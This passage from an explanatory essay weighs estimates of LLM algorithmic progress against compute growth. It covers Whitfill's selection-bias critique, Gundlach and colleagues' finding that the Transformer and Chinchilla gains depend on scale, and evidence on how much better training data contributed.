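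People inside the companies know their own compute figures, so their guesses are some evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of "maybe ~4x/year" from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The biggest gap in the public data is post-training, because developers have released too little about its compute to work out a trend.

Benchmark tuning pushes the estimates up. If developers train their models to do well on popular tests, scores will rise faster than the models' usefulness, and researchers will mistake some of the difference for better software. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

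*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises the most serious objection to the 2024 study, which assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. In reality, some are ahead of others, and the quality of a developer's methods may affect how much data and compute it chooses to use. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the study will attribute some of the methods' effect to data and underestimate software progress. If good methods let developers use less data, the study will overestimate software progress.

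Whitfill gives some evidence that the estimate of 2.8× a year is too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put the effect of extra training text at about 0.37, compared with 0.040 in the 2024 study. If 0.37 is right, the division that gave 0.9 now gives about 0.1, and the growth rate is roughly nine times too high. Because growth compounds, a rate nine times lower would turn 2.8× a year into about 1.1×.

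Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, but it may be less serious than that. Whitfill describes the factor of nine as a first pass and says that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already noticed the gap, and think it comes from the range of compute that their models cover. Their simpler check, which tracked the least compute needed to match older models, doesn't use the disputed number. In its slowest result, a halving time of 15 months, the compute needed still falls by a factor of 1.7 a year. But Whitfill's general point applies to nearly all estimates based on existing models, and he recommends experiments that assign the compute or the algorithm at random.

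### Compute's share of the growth

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5× a year. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses the same figure, along with a 3× yearly improvement in compute efficiency. If both rates hold, effective compute grows about 15× a year (5 × 3).

Because the two rates multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. Compute's share is

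$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5+\ln 3}=\frac{1.61}{2.71}\approx 59\%$$

and software supplies the other 41%. If efficiency improves by 10× a year instead, compute's share falls to 1.61/3.91, or about 41%. The table repeats the sum for the other estimates, always with compute growing 5× a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study with Whitfill's correction | 1.1× | 93% |
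| Low end of Ho's 80% interval | 2× | 70% |
| 2024 study; Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 59% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 47% |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 41% |
| MIRI's median | 16× | 37% |
| High end of Ho's 80% interval | 50× | 29% |

Algorithms and added computation contribute equally if efficiency also improves by 5× a year. That rate is well inside most of the error bars, so nobody can say with much confidence which contribution is larger. The two are also close on a different kind of measure. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker credit algorithms with 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

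An efficiency gain of 1× a year would mean that software contributed nothing. A few of the error bars extend that low, and Whitfill's correction comes close, but none of the central estimates is that low. The compute-only reading is therefore right only if the true figure is at the bottom of the range, while any figure below 5× would support the view that compute has mattered more than algorithms.

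This arithmetic treats compute and software as if they grew independently, but they may not have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many of the measured efficiency gains depend on how much compute developers use.

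## Where those gains come from and how far they depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for language models. They attribute most of the gain they can explain to two changes, both of which save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

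An innovation is scale-invariant if it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. For example, one that halves the compute needed for a tiny model also halves it for a huge one. The compute efficiency gain from a scale-dependent innovation increases with training compute, so it might be 3× in a small experiment and 300× in a large training run.

### Small improvements add little

Gundlach and colleagues swapped one component at a time in a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, usually for an older alternative. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. A newer optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) gave 1.67×, a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation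 function (the formula each unit applies to its input) gave 1.17×. The choice of step-size schedule made less than 5% difference.

These gains combine to less than their product. For four changes made since the original Transformer of 2017, the separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the measured gain from all four together was 1.33×. The full set of changes, including the switch to Transformers, gave 7.9× instead of the predicted 21.7×. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

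Some innovations are hard to test in tiny models, so the figures for these come from published estimates. They are about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which run only a few parts of a large network on each piece of text, about 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into units, and up to 3× for better data. Including them brings the total to about 76×, while the 2024 estimate is about 290 times larger.

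### From LSTMs to Transformers

Before 2017, the leading language models used a design called the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and must store whatever it will need later in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer uses attention to access any earlier word directly, and in training it processes all the words of a passage at once.

To see whether the Transformer's lead depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They subtracted 1.9 from each model's loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted a curve to the rest:

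$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, *A* is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

That small difference in $\alpha$ has large consequences. Cutting the removable part of the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes $(3.4/2.5)^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute, which is about 27 times as much for the Transformer and 98 times as much for the LSTM. The LSTM already needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach 3.4, and this ratio grows by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6, to about 29 at 2.5. In general, the ratio grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes the ratio about 2.4 times as large.

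By contrast, the smaller improvements since 2017 save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale. When the researchers undid four of them at once, α fell only from 0.093 to 0.089.

The 2023 figures come from extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the trend for notable models stood that year. There, the curve for the older-style Transformer is 0.81 above the floor. The LSTM's curve doesn't get that low until about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 1,400 times more. This would explain most of the missing gain, but it assumes that developers divided their compute well between model size and training text, which they didn't know how to do at first.

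### The Chinchilla rebalancing

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. By their formula, a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model about 29 times as big but train it on only about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so each would grow roughly tenfold here.

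*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but Gopher was trained on only a quarter as much text.

Kaplan's team went wrong partly because they experimented with small models, where the mistake wastes little compute. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the extra compute a developer uses by following Kaplan's advice. It gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at the 2023 level and 7 at 10^23 FLOP. So the gain from rebalancing also depends on scale, although it required no change to the network's design. The estimate assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before Chinchilla, and for many models outsiders don't know which recipe the developers used.

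### How reliable the total is

Gundlach and colleagues put the gains together as follows. The shares are again logarithmic.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain. That total is still smaller than the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. The gap may come from better data, untested innovations, or an error in the exponents.

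The exponents could well be wrong. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho objects that the researchers experimented below 10^18 FLOP (below 10^17 for LSTMs) and were "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He was discussing the paper's first version, but the revised one also relies on small experiments. Even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The experiments don't cover post-training.

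The 2026 ICML abstract gives a total of 6,930×, about twice the figure in the November 2026 revision. But the scale-dependent share was close to 90% in both, so the claim that two changes dominate is safer than any particular total.

That share may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) points out that Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain. Other researchers have estimated the gain at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. These two estimates disagree, but in both the gain keeps growing with compute.

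*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the same distinction, between "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" advances. From published results, it estimates gains of 20–50× for the Transformer and 7–11× for mixture-of-experts, and classes both as compute-dependent. Its examples of compute-independent advances have smaller gains, such as 1.7× for the newer encoding of word order.

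They also trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only some of the earlier words, made the smaller model need almost twice as much compute but made hardly any difference in the larger one. It was expected to do better in the larger model, though it never saved any compute in these tests. Three supposedly compute-independent changes together gave a 3.5× gain in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend in either case.

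### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. Ho doubts that algorithms alone explain the fast yearly rates. A rate of 10× a year would imply a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs don't look that different.

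Ho credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that the gains come from better data. Developers once trained models on largely uncurated web pages, but they now filter and mix their text carefully and add synthetic data aimed at the tasks they want the model to do. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, has had over $1 billion in revenue.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, can make efficiency gains look larger than they are. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the earlier model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. This apparent 33-fold gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't exist. Synthetic data written by a larger model raises the same problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that extra compute of this kind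 may heavily influence the relationship they measured. So part of what researchers call software progress may come from compute they didn't count.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared data and algorithms directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data gave a 12× gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7× gain. Together they gave about 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44×, so these gains overlap as well.

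This contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less than it seems to. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest item in their table. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered much less than work on data. They think work on models mainly made bigger training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which their small experiment couldn't measure.

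They also suspect that clean data matters less to large models, which have the capacity to learn from nearly everything. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) provide evidence for this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They compared training on a sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with training on five filtered versions of that sample. A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on filtered text. Models with 330 million or more did better with the unfiltered text, provided that they were trained for long enough. These larger models could even benefit from extra documents whose words were in random order.

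Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering the whole archive would stop being worthwhile at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, so filtering still makes sense. As they point out, this fits Sutton's lesson closely. A filter contains people's judgement about which text is worth learning from, and it helps at small scale but hinders learning at large scale.

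Ho concludes that data and scale dependence both play an important part, though he isn't sure the numbers add up for either. He thinks data better explains why models improved in the year before his review, when training compute grew little. Steven Byrnes estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improvements to the learning algorithm itself amount to "the Transformer itself, plus another maybe 10× since 2018". Over the eight years to 2026, 10× is only about 1.3× a year. If Byrnes is right, the faster yearly estimates must mostly reflect something else, such as data, post-training or the Transformer's growing lead.

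### What scale dependence means for the compute-only reading

These findings support the compute-only reading. Most of the small changes do little, and the big ones bring their full gains only to developers who can afford large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10^16 FLOP may have been only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives over ten years. Using figures from the first version of their paper, Forethought compares a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, given the actual growth in compute, with a gain of 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the top models' training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than its estimates of the gains from better algorithms. It describes the contribution of those gains to the most capable models as modest.

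Growing compute can also be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. A researcher who used LSTMs as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even though all the models use the same algorithm.

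Compute even affects which ideas researchers discover. Someone who tried sparse attention only in Sanderson's smaller model would have had good reason to abandon it.

But the extra compute would have achieved far less without better algorithms. If the fitted curves hold, an LSTM trained with the full 2023 compute budget would only match an older-style Transformer trained with roughly 1/240 as much compute. The Chinchilla result is even stronger evidence against the compute-only reading, because it doesn't depend on a long extrapolation. DeepMind trained two models with the same compute, and the one with a quarter as many parameters performed better.

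Sutton asks for methods whose advantage grows with compute, and a scale-dependent innovation is very close to that. The LSTM is also a general learning method with no built-in rules of grammar, but it scales less well than the transformer. Avoiding built-in human knowledge was therefore not enough to make a method scale well. Researchers still had to find the transformer in 2017 and, in 2022, a better rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training text.
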